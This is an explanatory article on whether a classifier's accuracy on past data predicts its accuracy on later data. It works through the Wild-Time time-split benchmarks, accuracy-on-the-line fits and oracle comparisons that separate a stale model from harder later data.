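# Does accuracy on past data predict accuracy on future data? Time-split benchmarks and temporal drift

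## What does it mean for past accuracy to predict future accuracy?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new examples into categories. Developers judge it by its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, and usually measure this on data from the same period as the data it learned from. People then use the classifier on data from later years, after things such as fashions, vocabulary and medical practice have changed, and its accuracy often falls. Researchers call this change in the data temporal drift, or temporal distribution shift.

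Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits from American high school yearbooks, dated 1905 to 2013, in *A Century of Portraits*. The format hardly varies over the century, but the students' appearance does, with finger waves in the 1930s, flipped hair and distinctive glasses in the 1960s, perms in the 1980s, and broader smiles in most decades than in the one before. For *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of five timestamped datasets, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the portraits from before 1970 to label each student as male or female. It labelled about 98% of unseen portraits from the training years correctly, and 79.5% of the later ones. What, if anything, could a developer in 1970 have inferred from the first figure about accuracy on later portraits?

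### Held-out sets and time splits

A model can memorise the examples it learned from, so developers divide their data in two. They fit the model to the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set, which they keep out of training. They usually choose the test examples at random, which gives them a random held-out set. One student from the class of 1952 might then be in the training set and a classmate in the test set.

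*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together make a test-set score a sound estimate of accuracy on new data. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them. The third condition is easy to meet, since with 10,000 test images the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). The second condition fails when the distribution changes over time. Accuracy on a random sample of portraits from 1930 to 1969 is a reliable estimate of accuracy on other portraits from those years, but no sampling theorem extends that estimate to portraits from 1985.

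A time split puts the change of period into the test. Every training example is older than every test example, and the time gap is the time between the end of the training data and the test data: about five years for a portrait from 1975 and twenty-five for one from 1995, if training stops at 1970. Two scores then describe each model:

- Past accuracy is its accuracy on held-out examples from the training period. For the yearbooks, Yao and colleagues held back 10% of the portraits from each training year. Papers often call this in-distribution accuracy.
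- Future accuracy is its accuracy on examples from after the training period. Papers often call this out-of-distribution accuracy.

A model's decay is its past accuracy minus its future accuracy. For the yearbook classifier, it is about 18.5 points. That figure combines many time gaps, because Yao and colleagues compute accuracy for each later year and take the unweighted average. They also report accuracy in the worst year, which was 63% for the same classifier.

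### Three ways the data can drift

Here, x is the input (a portrait, say) and y is its correct label. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) gives the proportions of the classes, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input.

In covariate drift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the cartoon looks very different from the training photographs.

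In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. One Wild-Time task is to assign a research paper to its subject category from the title alone. Yao and colleagues point out that the phrase "neural network attack" was first popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A model that learned the old association will misfile new papers even though it has seen the phrase many times.

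In label drift, P(y) changes. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of tweets by US politicians, labeled by party. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

These definitions overlap because a change in class proportions can change P(y|x) even if no politician writes differently. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x), so if a tweet's wording gives no hint of the author's party, the odds of each party are the same as in the whole collection. For such a tweet, "Republican" was the right guess about two times in three in 2015 and about one time in three in 2020.

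In real data, the kinds of drift rarely occur alone, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens*. They see both covariate and concept drift in the yearbooks, whereas Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, describe the drift there as mainly a change in P(x). Both readings are defensible, because the answer depends largely on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole portrait, its relation to the label stays the same, since a portrait of a boy shows a boy in any decade. But if a classifier relies mostly on hair length and boys start to grow their hair, the relation between that feature and the label changes. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the task in their text data, because they thought it too hard.

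### Three meanings of "predict"

"Past accuracy predicts future accuracy" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the two are equal, so a model with 90% accuracy today will have 90% accuracy in five years. It can mean that future accuracy is different, probably lower, but that the same formula predicts it from past accuracy for every model. Or it can mean only that the ranking holds, so the best model on past data is also the best on future data.

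If past and future accuracy were exactly equal, the other two claims would also be true. Otherwise, one claim can be true while another is false, as the table illustrates with three invented models. Each cell gives past accuracy and then future accuracy, in per cent.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Model C | Equal? | One formula? | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 90 → 90 | 85 → 85 | 80 → 80 | yes | yes | yes |
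| Orderly loss | 90 → 78 | 85 → 71 | 80 → 64 | no | yes | yes |
| Uneven loss | 90 → 84 | 85 → 61 | 80 → 60 | no | no | yes |
| Reversal | 90 → 60 | 85 → 65 | 80 → 70 | no | yes | no |
| Near tie | 90 → 89 | 89 → 90 | 88 → 88 | within a point | within a point | no |

Under orderly loss, future accuracy is 1.4 times past accuracy minus 48. Under uneven loss, the ranking stays the same, but a straight line through A and C would put B at 72%, eleven points too high. Some curve will always pass through three points, so a formula is useful only if it also fits a fourth model that wasn't used to choose it. In the reversal, future accuracy is 150 minus past accuracy, so the model with the best past score has the worst future score. In the near tie, every model's past score is close to its future score, but the top model still changes.

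Which claim matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use needs the level, while a team that has committed to using one of ten candidate models needs only the ranking.

In a well-known case that is not a time split, equality fails but the other two claims largely hold. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection process with images from the same website and a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-152, a widely used network that scored 78.3% on the old test set, this formula gives 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The ranking barely changed. Near the top, the original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but only 0.4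 points had separated them on the old test set.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet supports inferences about rankings much better than inferences about error rates. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues more generally that rankings, not accuracy figures, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. The evidence comes mostly from new datasets of the same kind rather than data from later years, so it is plausible but not established that rankings stay stable over time.

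### How to read an accuracy line

Testing the second and third claims requires many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard procedure. Researchers train many models on the same data, varying the architecture, training set size, optimisation method and random seed. They measure each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from the changed distribution, and plot each model as a dot. For a time split, past accuracy goes on the horizontal axis and future accuracy on the vertical axis. Models with no decay fall on the diagonal, and models that have lost accuracy fall below it. If the dots fall along a straight line, that line is the accuracy line.

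Accuracy as a plain percentage must lie between 0 and 100%, so a sloping straight line can describe it only over part of that range. The ImageNet formula is inaccurate at the low end. An older image-recognition method in the same study scored 35.1% on the original test set. The formula predicts 18.8% on the new one, but the measured accuracy was 24.1%. For original accuracies below about 18%, the formula predicts negative accuracies on the new test set.

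Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform to both axes. Let Φ(z) be the share of the area under the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of z. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 90% becomes 1.28 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of going from 50% to 51%. The larger distance seems reasonable, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

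Miller and colleagues found clearly straighter lines on this scale, but it may not be the only suitable one. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) fitted 66 ImageNet models almost as well with two straight line segments on plain percentages.

On the probit scale the accuracy line has the equation

Φ⁻¹(future accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(past accuracy) + intercept.

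Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give fitted values for several changes of test set. One is a rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. Treat the rebuilt set as "the future" for the sake of the arithmetic, and take a model with 90% past accuracy:

1. The probit of 0.90 is 1.282.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.079, and adding the intercept gives 0.863.
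3. Φ(0.863) is 0.806, so the predicted future accuracy is 80.6%.

The same steps turn 80% into 68.9% and 95% into 87.9%. As the models get better, the loss shrinks from 11.1 points to 9.4 and then to 7.1, so a slope below 1 here does not mean that better models lose more points. Recht and colleagues, who built that test set, fitted a line to plain percentages and got a slope of 1.69. The two slopes describe much the same pattern on different scales, so a slope is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

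The third number is R², the share of the variation in future accuracy (on the plotted scale) that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every dot lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average for every model. For the CIFAR-10 example, R² is 0.999. On satellite images whose test set comes from later years, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 across 162 models. Baek and colleagues fitted a line for tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital and got a slope of 0.373, but the R² was only 0.263, so that slope is close to useless. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from the new one.

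A high R² can overstate how well past accuracy predicts the ranking of models on future data. If the models range from very poor to very good, the fitted line can explain nearly all the variation even when the best five, whose scores are close together, rank differently on past and future data. Someone choosing among those five should check how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy within that group.

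Fitting the line also requires labelled data from the future for at least some models, which a developer in 1970 doesn't have. Baek and colleagues found a partial solution for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires new inputs but no labels. When the models' accuracies fall close to a line, the line for agreement has almost the same slope and intercept. The developer still has to wait for the new inputs.

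### Two uses of the word "slope"

Papers on drift also use "slope" in a different sense, to mean the speed at which one model gets worse. Luu and colleagues fit a line to performance against the number of years between training data and test data, and its slope is the number of points lost per year. They found a loss of 7.72 F1 points a year for guessing a politician's party from a tweet and 0.26 for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Holzinger and Colletti likewise call the slope of a single model's curve its rate of forgetting.

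The slope of the accuracy line and the rate at which each model loses accuracy can vary independently. Suppose three models start at 90%, 85% and 80%, and each loses two points a year. After five years they are at 80%, 75% and 70%. In plain percentages, the accuracy line has a slope of exactly 1, as it would with no drift, and the whole loss appears in the intercept, which is −10. From here on, "slope" refers to the accuracy line across many models, and "loss per year" refers to how fast one model declines.

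## How are the time-split benchmarks built, and what changes in each?

A time-split benchmark needs dated examples, labels that follow the same scheme for years, and a task where it makes sense to train on the past and test on the future. Image datasets whose distribution changes because of time itself are rare, according to *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (Pegeot, 2025). One of the paper's examples, AmsterTime, has only 2,500 images, which match street views of Amsterdam to archive photographs of the same scenes. For Wild-Time, the benchmark that includes the yearbook portraits, Yao and colleagues adapted five existing collections.

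### The five datasets

Wild-Time has six tasks, because the hospital records serve for two.

| Task | Input | Label | Training years | Test years | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | greyscale portrait | male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 37,189 | small convolutional network |
| FMoW-Time | satellite image | 62 types of land or building use | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 141,696 | DenseNet-121 |
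| HuffPost | news headline | 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 63,907 | DistilBERT |
| arXiv | title of a research paper | 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 2,057,952 | DistilBERT |
| MIMIC-Readmission | codes for diagnoses and treatments | back in hospital within 15 days, or not | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 270,617 | Transformer |
| MIMIC-Mortality | the same codes | died in hospital, or not | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 270,617 | Transformer |

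The yearbook network has only four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. DenseNet-121 is a much deeper image network, already trained on ImageNet before it is used here. DistilBERT is a compact language model already trained on general text. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, takes medical codes as input here instead of words.

The paper is inconsistent in several places, and some of the counts above differ from those in its main text. The totals above match the sums of the period-by-period counts in the appendix. The 33,431 portraits and 216,487 hospital admissions in the main text are only the training shares, and the 118,886 satellite images in its overview figure exclude the held-out images from the training years. For Yearbook, the appendix totals include the 828 portraits from 1970 on both sides of the split.

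The most important discrepancy is in the split date for FMoW-Time. The main text gives it as after 2015 and a passage in the appendix gives it as after 2013, but the image counts fit only a split between 2012 and 2013. An image from 2016 is therefore four years beyond the training data, rather than one year as the main text implies.

**Yearbook.** The portraits come from 128 high schools in 27 states. Yao and colleagues drop the years before 1930, which have few portraits, and shrink each image from 96 to 32 pixels a side. Most fine facial detail disappears at that size, so a classifier probably relies on coarse cues such as hair. Fashion, the mix of students, and the ratio of boys to girls in the data all change over time. The training set has only 14,901 portraits.

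**FMoW-Time** takes its images from Functional Map of the World, which covers more than 200 countries, and labels each image with the purpose of the land or buildings, such as housing or a park. Yao and colleagues took their version from *WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues. The held-out images from the training years and the later images both show different places from the training images, so a model can't raise its score on either set by recognising a place from training.

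Construction and environmental change alter what the satellites photograph. Changes in the satellites and their cameras could also alter the images, and the benchmark cannot separate these causes. The images are spread very unevenly over time, with 1,903 from 2002 and 27,842 from 2012. About three-quarters of the training images date from 2010 to 2012, so most are only a few years older than the test images. That may be one reason accuracy falls less here than on the other tasks.

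**HuffPost.** The source collection has about 200,000 *Huffington Post* headlines in 41 categories. Yao and colleagues kept the 11 categories that appear in every year, including Business, Crime, Sports and Tech. The data cover 2012 to 2018, although one passage in the paper gives the years as 2012 to 2022. *Wild-Time-Data*, a repackaged version of the datasets, also lists 2012 to 2018.

The drift is mostly in the news. A Tech headline from the training years is about the failure of an app in Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and one from the test years is about a Tesla that crashed, possibly on autopilot. New names and subjects like these are covariate drift. Concept drift can also occur, for instance if a company once known for its products becomes known for a fraud trial, so that its name now indicates Crime instead of Business. Keeping only the permanent categories excludes the arrival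 of new ones, which a working news site would also have to handle.

The **arXiv** dataset is by far the largest, with more than a million papers in the training years. Both the vocabulary of research and how papers are classified change over time. In the benchmark's clearest case of concept drift, work on neural network attacks moved from computer security to machine learning. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with one paper from each side of the split.

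They date each paper by its latest update, not its first appearance, so a 2012 paper last revised in 2018 is a test example for 2018. No paper is dated earlier than it first appeared, but some old papers end up in the test years, which probably makes the measured decay a little smaller than it should be.

**MIMIC-IV** contains records of patients admitted through the emergency department or intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect privacy, the database gives the year of admission only as a three-year range, so the benchmark has four periods, two for training and two for testing. Yao and colleagues attribute the drift to new treatments and changes in the patient population.

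Record-keeping may have changed too. The paper describes the inputs as ICD-9 codes, from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, but American hospitals switched to the tenth revision, ICD-10, in October 2015, during the first test period. Any trace of that switch in the model's input data could not be distinguished from a change in medicine.

Yao and colleagues plotted class proportions over time and found that they change in every Wild-Time dataset, so each has some label drift. They did not separate covariate drift from concept drift, which they list as a limitation. Wild-Time can therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses on each task, but it cannot identify which kind of drift caused the loss.

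### One split date or many

Wild-Time has two test procedures. The main one, Eval-Fix, uses a single split date. A model learns from everything up to that date, and Yao and colleagues then measure its accuracy R(t) separately in each later period t. With n later periods, the two summary scores are

Average = (1/n) × the sum of R(t) over all n periods

Worst = the smallest R(t).

Every period has equal weight, so the 3,850 FMoW-Time images from 2013 count as much as the 15,959 from 2016. The hospital tasks have only two test periods, so the worst score is the lower of the two. Past accuracy is also an average over the training periods. For the hospital records, Yao and colleagues hold back 20% of each period instead of 10%. They choose settings such as the learning rate using only data from the training years, as a real developer would have to.

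The other procedure, Eval-Stream, imitates a team that updates its model regularly. The model goes through the periods in order, and after each one Yao and colleagues test it on the next K periods. The results form a matrix in which R(i, j) is the accuracy in period j of the model as it stood after period i. Here is an invented example with K = 2, in per cent:

| Model after | Tested on 2013 | Tested on 2014 | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2016 |
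|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 72 | 70 | | |
| 2013 | | 74 | 71 | |
| 2014 | | | 75 | 69 |

With T rows, the summary scores are

Average = (1/(T × K)) × the sum of all the R(i, j) with j from i + 1 to i + K

Worst = (1/T) × the sum over the rows of the smallest R(i, j) in each row.

In the example, the average is 431/6, or 71.8%, and the worst score is (70 + 71 + 69)/3, or 70%. Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, three for HuffPost, and one three-year period for the hospital tasks.

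Eval-Fix amounts to one row of this matrix, extended to the last period. Eval-Stream uses many rows, so its result depends less on any one date. But both Eval-Stream scores start at j = i + 1, so they measure future accuracy but don't measure how far it has fallen from accuracy on held-out data from the training period. Training also differs. The yearbook model gets 3,000 training steps under Eval-Fix, and 100 steps for each new year under Eval-Stream. The paired past and future scores that Yao and colleagues report come from Eval-Fix.

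### How much accuracy ordinary training loses

The table shows results for ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error over all the training examples and ignores their dates. The last column is the score in the worst future period.

| Task | Past | Future | Decay (points) | Share of past score lost | Worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.5 | 19% | 63.09 |
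| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.0 | 7% | 46.00 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 9.0 | 11% | 68.71 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.8 | 15% | 44.09 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.7 | 16% | 59.46 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.0 | 20% | 65.80 |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for MIMIC-Mortality, which Yao and colleagues score by AUC. Most patients survive, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have high accuracy but be useless. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, and random guessing gives 50%.

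Every score falls, but by very different amounts. Yearbook's drop is between four and five times as large as FMoW-Time's in percentage points. It is about twelve times as large on the probit scale, where Yearbook falls from 2.05 to 0.82 and FMoW-Time from 0.20 to 0.10.

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but these figures don't support it. The six losses average 11.5 points, or 15% of the past score. Yao and colleagues also report past and future scores for twelve other training methods, two of which apply only to images. Including them lowers the averages to 10.7 points and 14%. Comparing ordinary training's past score with its score in the worst future period gives a drop of 17.7 points, or 22%, but that is a different measure.

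The 20% may be left over from an earlier version of the benchmark. A workshop paper by Yao and colleagues described seven datasets and a drop of 21%, and the final paper still mentions seven datasets in one place. The best summary of the published scores is a loss of about 11 points, ranging from 4 to 18.

These numbers are reported to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that. Each is an average over three training runs that differ only in their random seed. The standard deviation of future accuracy across runs is 6.2 points on Yearbook and 9.0 on MIMIC-Mortality. A single run of the same code could easily show accuracy on Yearbook falling by 12 points, or by 25.

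The FMoW-Time results vary little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but the published figures differ. The project's website, Wild-Time's *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, gives ordinary training an average future accuracy of 51.99% and a worst year of 48.79%, while the paper gives 54.07% and 46.00%. A different choice of test years could explain both the lower average and the better worst year, but the website doesn't give a reason. The two-point gap between the averages matters because the whole drop in accuracy in the paper is only four points.

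### Selection for decay

Yao and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. It had to contain real data with dates, for a task in which training on the past and testing on the future is natural. Accuracy had to be substantially lower in the test years than in the training years. The decline also had to be gradual, because existing benchmarks already covered sudden changes and a model has a better chance of learning from a gradual trend.

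The second condition guarantees a loss on all six tasks, so Wild-Time can't show how common decay is. It does show that large losses occur in several quite different fields. But the average loss of 11 points comes from tasks chosen for their losses, so there is no reason to expect the same figure on a new task.

Yao and colleagues describe two datasets that failed the conditions. In the first, a model predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target protein. They trained it on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2017 to 2020. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. The model scored 0.357, compared with 0.724 for a model whose training data included all the years. The drop was larger than on any of the six tasks, but it happened all at once in 2017, so they left the dataset out. Their released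 code can still load it.

In the second dataset, a model sorts weather measurements into nine classes of precipitation. Training on about seven months from autumn 2018 and testing on the following spring and summer gave 46.1% accuracy, and training on all the months gave 47.6%. Yao and colleagues saw no clear gap and excluded this dataset too. It was perhaps a poor test of long-term drift anyway, since it covers a single year and the main change is the season. The second condition is also loose, because they give no figure for how large a "substantial" drop must be. FMoW-Time, which they included, has a gap of 3.7 points by the same comparison.

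Yao and colleagues also chose each dataset's split date based on results. They considered dates that put between 40% and 80% of the periods in the training set, ran ordinary training for each, and kept the date with the largest gap between past and future accuracy. On their measurements, a model trained on portraits up to 1980 instead of 1970 would have lost less accuracy. Because scores vary from run to run, choosing the largest gap also tends to favour one that chance has inflated. Users of the released code can check how much this matters by setting a different date.

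Choosing the date this way biases the measured decay upwards, most directly for ordinary training, because the date was picked using that method. Other methods might look slightly better by comparison than they would at a neutral date. The choice has less effect on whether the best model on past data stays best, because the procedure favours neither splits where the models' ranking changes nor splits where it holds.

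Some time splits show very little loss, including two in an appendix to *WILDS*. Koh and colleagues trained BERT, the larger language model from which DistilBERT derives, to predict a customer's rating, from one to five stars, from the text of the review. For the Amazon split, they trained it on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013. Its accuracy on reviews from 2014 to 2018 averaged 76.0%, and was 75.4% in the worst year. To measure the benefit of up-to-date training data, they then trained a second model on reviews from the later years. It was more accurate in every year, but by at most 1.1 points.

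They did the same with Yelp reviews of local businesses, training on 2006 to 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2019. Average accuracy was again 76.0%, and up-to-date training data helped most in 2018, by 3.1 points.

This comparison does not measure decay, but Koh and colleagues also report accuracy on the training reviews themselves, where a model usually does better than on held-out reviews from the same years. That accuracy was 75.0% for Amazon and 71.4% for Yelp, both lower than the accuracy on later reviews, so by this measure there was no decay over five or six years. Luu and colleagues similarly found only a small yearly loss for ratings of restaurant reviews. Words like "delicious" and "disappointing" presumably stay connected to a star rating much longer than a politician's name stays connected to a news category.

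Koh and colleagues left both time splits out of the benchmark. Their official Amazon dataset instead tests the change from familiar reviewers to new ones. If other researchers also leave out time splits that show small losses, the published benchmarks will make temporal decay look more common than it is.

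## Is the model out of date, or is the later data harder?

The yearbook classifier lost 18.5 points after 1970, and there are two possible reasons. The model may be out of date, meaning that what it learned from older portraits no longer fits the newer ones, which new training data can fix. Or the newer portraits may be harder for any model, including one trained on them. If boys and girls start to wear their hair alike, for instance, a small grey portrait contains less evidence of the student's sex, and retraining cannot restore it.

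To separate the two, researchers train another model on data from the later period and measure its accuracy on held-out examples from that period, which gives the oracle accuracy. Suppose that a model has 95% past accuracy and 76% future accuracy, and that the oracle accuracy is 80%. Then

95 − 76 = (95 − 80) + (80 − 76), or 19 = 15 + 4.

Difficulty accounts for 15 of the 19 lost points and staleness for 4, so retraining would recover only about 4. A model can also be stale even if its accuracy hasn't dropped. If the model had scored 80% in both periods and the oracle accuracy were 90%, retraining would add 10 points.

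### Measures that use an oracle

Iovine and colleagues built a set of measures on this comparison. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Their basic quantity is the ratio

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where the denominator is the oracle accuracy. They set any ratio above 1 to exactly 1. In the example above, the ratio is 76/80, or 0.95. They then define three summary measures:

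- The temporal adaptation score is the model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the average oracle accuracy over the same periods.
- The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least some threshold δ.
- The drift horizon is the number of periods until a running total of changes in accuracy passes a threshold λ. The total starts at S₀ = 0 and follows S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε), where ε is a small allowance for random fluctuation.

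On Yearbook, they compared seven training methods and got average adaptation scores between 96.2% and 97.8%. Their main example is a method that combines contrastive learning with a classifier designed for data streams. Around 1970, its past accuracy was about 99% and its future accuracy about 77%, but its adaptation score was about 90%. They conclude that the drop in accuracy is largely due to harder data. These figures imply an oracle accuracy of roughly 86%, so about 13 of the 22 lost points would come from harder data. The other 9, still a substantial loss, would come from the model being out of date.

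In a two-dimensional plot of the portraits' features, the male and female clusters overlap more in later decades. This also suggests that the later portraits are harder to classify, but the overlap depends on which features the network extracts, and a different network might still separate the classes.

On the FMoW-Time satellite images, they report that fine-tuning, which here means updating one model year by year, had a past accuracy of 32.5%, a future accuracy of 27.1% and an adaptation score of 75.9%. Its average stability horizon was 5.1 years and its average drift horizon was 6.4 years. These results don't support a rule of retraining every five years.

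The threshold δ was 0.6, so a model counted as stable while it kept at least 60% of the oracle accuracy. If the oracle accuracy is 32%, the model can fall to about 19% and still pass. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 for users who can accept a 10% loss. Fine-tuning kept only about 76% of the oracle accuracy on average, so its horizon at 0.9 would almost certainly be much shorter.

The observation window was also only six years. The stability horizons for the ten starting years were 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6. Four of those models were still above the threshold when the window ended, so even for δ = 0.6 the average of 5.1 is probably too low. The average drift horizon of 6.4 years is even less reliable, because eight of the ten models never crossed the drift threshold and were assigned a placeholder value of 7. All six methods had average drift horizons between 6.0 and 6.7 years, which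 Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. The fine-tuning results don't support that, since most of those models showed no drift by this measure.

The drift horizon also uses raw accuracy instead of the ratio to the oracle, so harder data raises the total just as an out-of-date model does. An improvement in accuracy raises it too, because the measure uses the absolute value.

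Capping the ratio at 1 makes an up-to-date model look slightly stale, because ratios of 1.05 and 0.95 average 1.00 without the cap and 0.975 with it. The score is also a poor guide to which model to use, because each method has its own oracle, and a method that is equally weak in every year can score well. On Yearbook, fine-tuning and a continual learning method called A-GEM both had an adaptation score of 96.2%, although fine-tuning's future accuracy was 92.4% and A-GEM's was 87.2%.

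The oracle's accuracy also depends on how much data it was trained on. For ordinary training, Iovine and colleagues trained a separate model on each year's data alone. FMoW-Time has far fewer images from some years than from others, so low oracle accuracy for a year may be due to few images rather than hard ones. Past accuracy averaged 31.9% when models were trained this way, while Yao and colleagues got 58.1% by training on all the years up to 2012 together. If the oracle is too weak, the later data looks harder than it is and the older model looks less out of date than it is.

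### Training on both periods

Yao and colleagues checked this for Wild-Time by training a model on data from all the years, past and future, and testing it on the original future test set. If the later examples were just hard, this mixed training should help little. The table uses the mixed score in place of the oracle accuracy and splits each loss as before.

| Task | Past | Future | Future, mixed training | Difficulty (points) | Staleness (points) |
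|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 94.57 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 57.80 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 78.11 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 52.12 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (AUC) | 90.89 | 72.89 | 91.00 | −0.1 | 18.1 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 57.18 | 15.8 | −4.2 |

On five of the six tasks, mixed training recovers at least about four-fifths of the loss. Yao and colleagues describe large gaps between the two kinds of training on all the tasks and conclude that difficulty does not explain the drops. For hospital readmission, however, adding data from the later years lowered the score by about four points. This may be chance, since ordinary training's future accuracy on that task has a standard deviation of 3.45 points between runs. Either way, the check gives no evidence that the readmission model was out of date.

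The appendix also lists 81.98% as the Yearbook score without mixed training, but this is the fine-tuning result from the main comparison. The table above uses the ordinary-training result, 79.50%.

Mixed training is also biased, because it adds more data as well as newer data. The Yearbook training set more than doubles, so some of the 15 points may come from the extra portraits, whatever their date. The future test set also contains every example from the later years, so any overlap with the mixed training data would inflate the mixed scores. There is little sign of this, since only one mixed score exceeds the past score, by 0.1 points.

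On Yearbook, the mixed model averaged nearly 95% accuracy over all the later years, which suggests that most later portraits are not too ambiguous to classify. Portraits from some years may be, since the model scored only 78.6% in its worst year.

### Ageing a model or changing its training data

Both checks combine two experiments that many studies run separately. The first is to train a model once and test it on successive later periods. The second is to fix the test set and vary the period of the training data. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) say the first measures "temporal model deterioration" and the second measures "temporal domain adaptation".

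Testing one model on successively later data can show that its score falls, but not why, because the test sets may differ in difficulty. With a fixed test set, difficulty is the same for every model, so a better score from newer training data is evidence that the older model was out of date. It is not evidence that the older model's score ever fell. Agarwal and Nenkova criticise earlier work for drawing conclusions about deterioration from fixed test sets. Luu and colleagues chose fixed test sets to keep difficulty out of the comparison, and describe the shortfall of an older model as a kind of "regret". These positions don't conflict, because the two designs measure different things.

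Agarwal and Nenkova ran both on four English tasks whose correct answers do not depend on the date:

- finding names of people, places and organisations in tweets from 2014 to 2019
- restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences from 1987 to 2004
- telling positive from negative Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018
- assigning *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004 to one of eight subject areas, such as Sports.

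They divided the tweets into one-year periods and the other datasets into three-year periods, then trained a model on each period and tested it on every later one. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The old model was trained on the first period and the new model on the second-to-last.

| Task | Old model, next period | Old model, last period | New model, last period | Change in old model's score | Part due to the test data | Part due to age |
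|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | +10.3 | +12.5 | −2.2 |
| Capitals | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | −3.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | +4.0 | +9.0 | −5.0 |
| Subject areas | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | −6.0 | +2.4 | −8.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. The first and third scores both come from models tested one period after their training data, so the difference between them comes mainly from the test data. The difference between the second and third scores is the performance lost by using the older model.

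The old model scored lower than the new one on all four tasks, but its own score fell over time on only two. On the other two, tweets and reviews, the later test data was easy enough to fully offset the effect of the model being out of date. Someone who monitored only the old model's score on tweets would have seen it rise by ten points and found no reason to retrain.

Averaged over all starting periods, RoBERTa's score fell significantly only for subject areas, and it rose significantly for reviews. Training on newer data instead of the oldest data raised scores significantly on every task, by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 points. Each significance test uses only ten differences, which share models and test sets, so the p-values are rough. The tweet dataset was too small to divide further, so the design has no held-out test from the training period, and any loss between that period and the next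 could not be measured.

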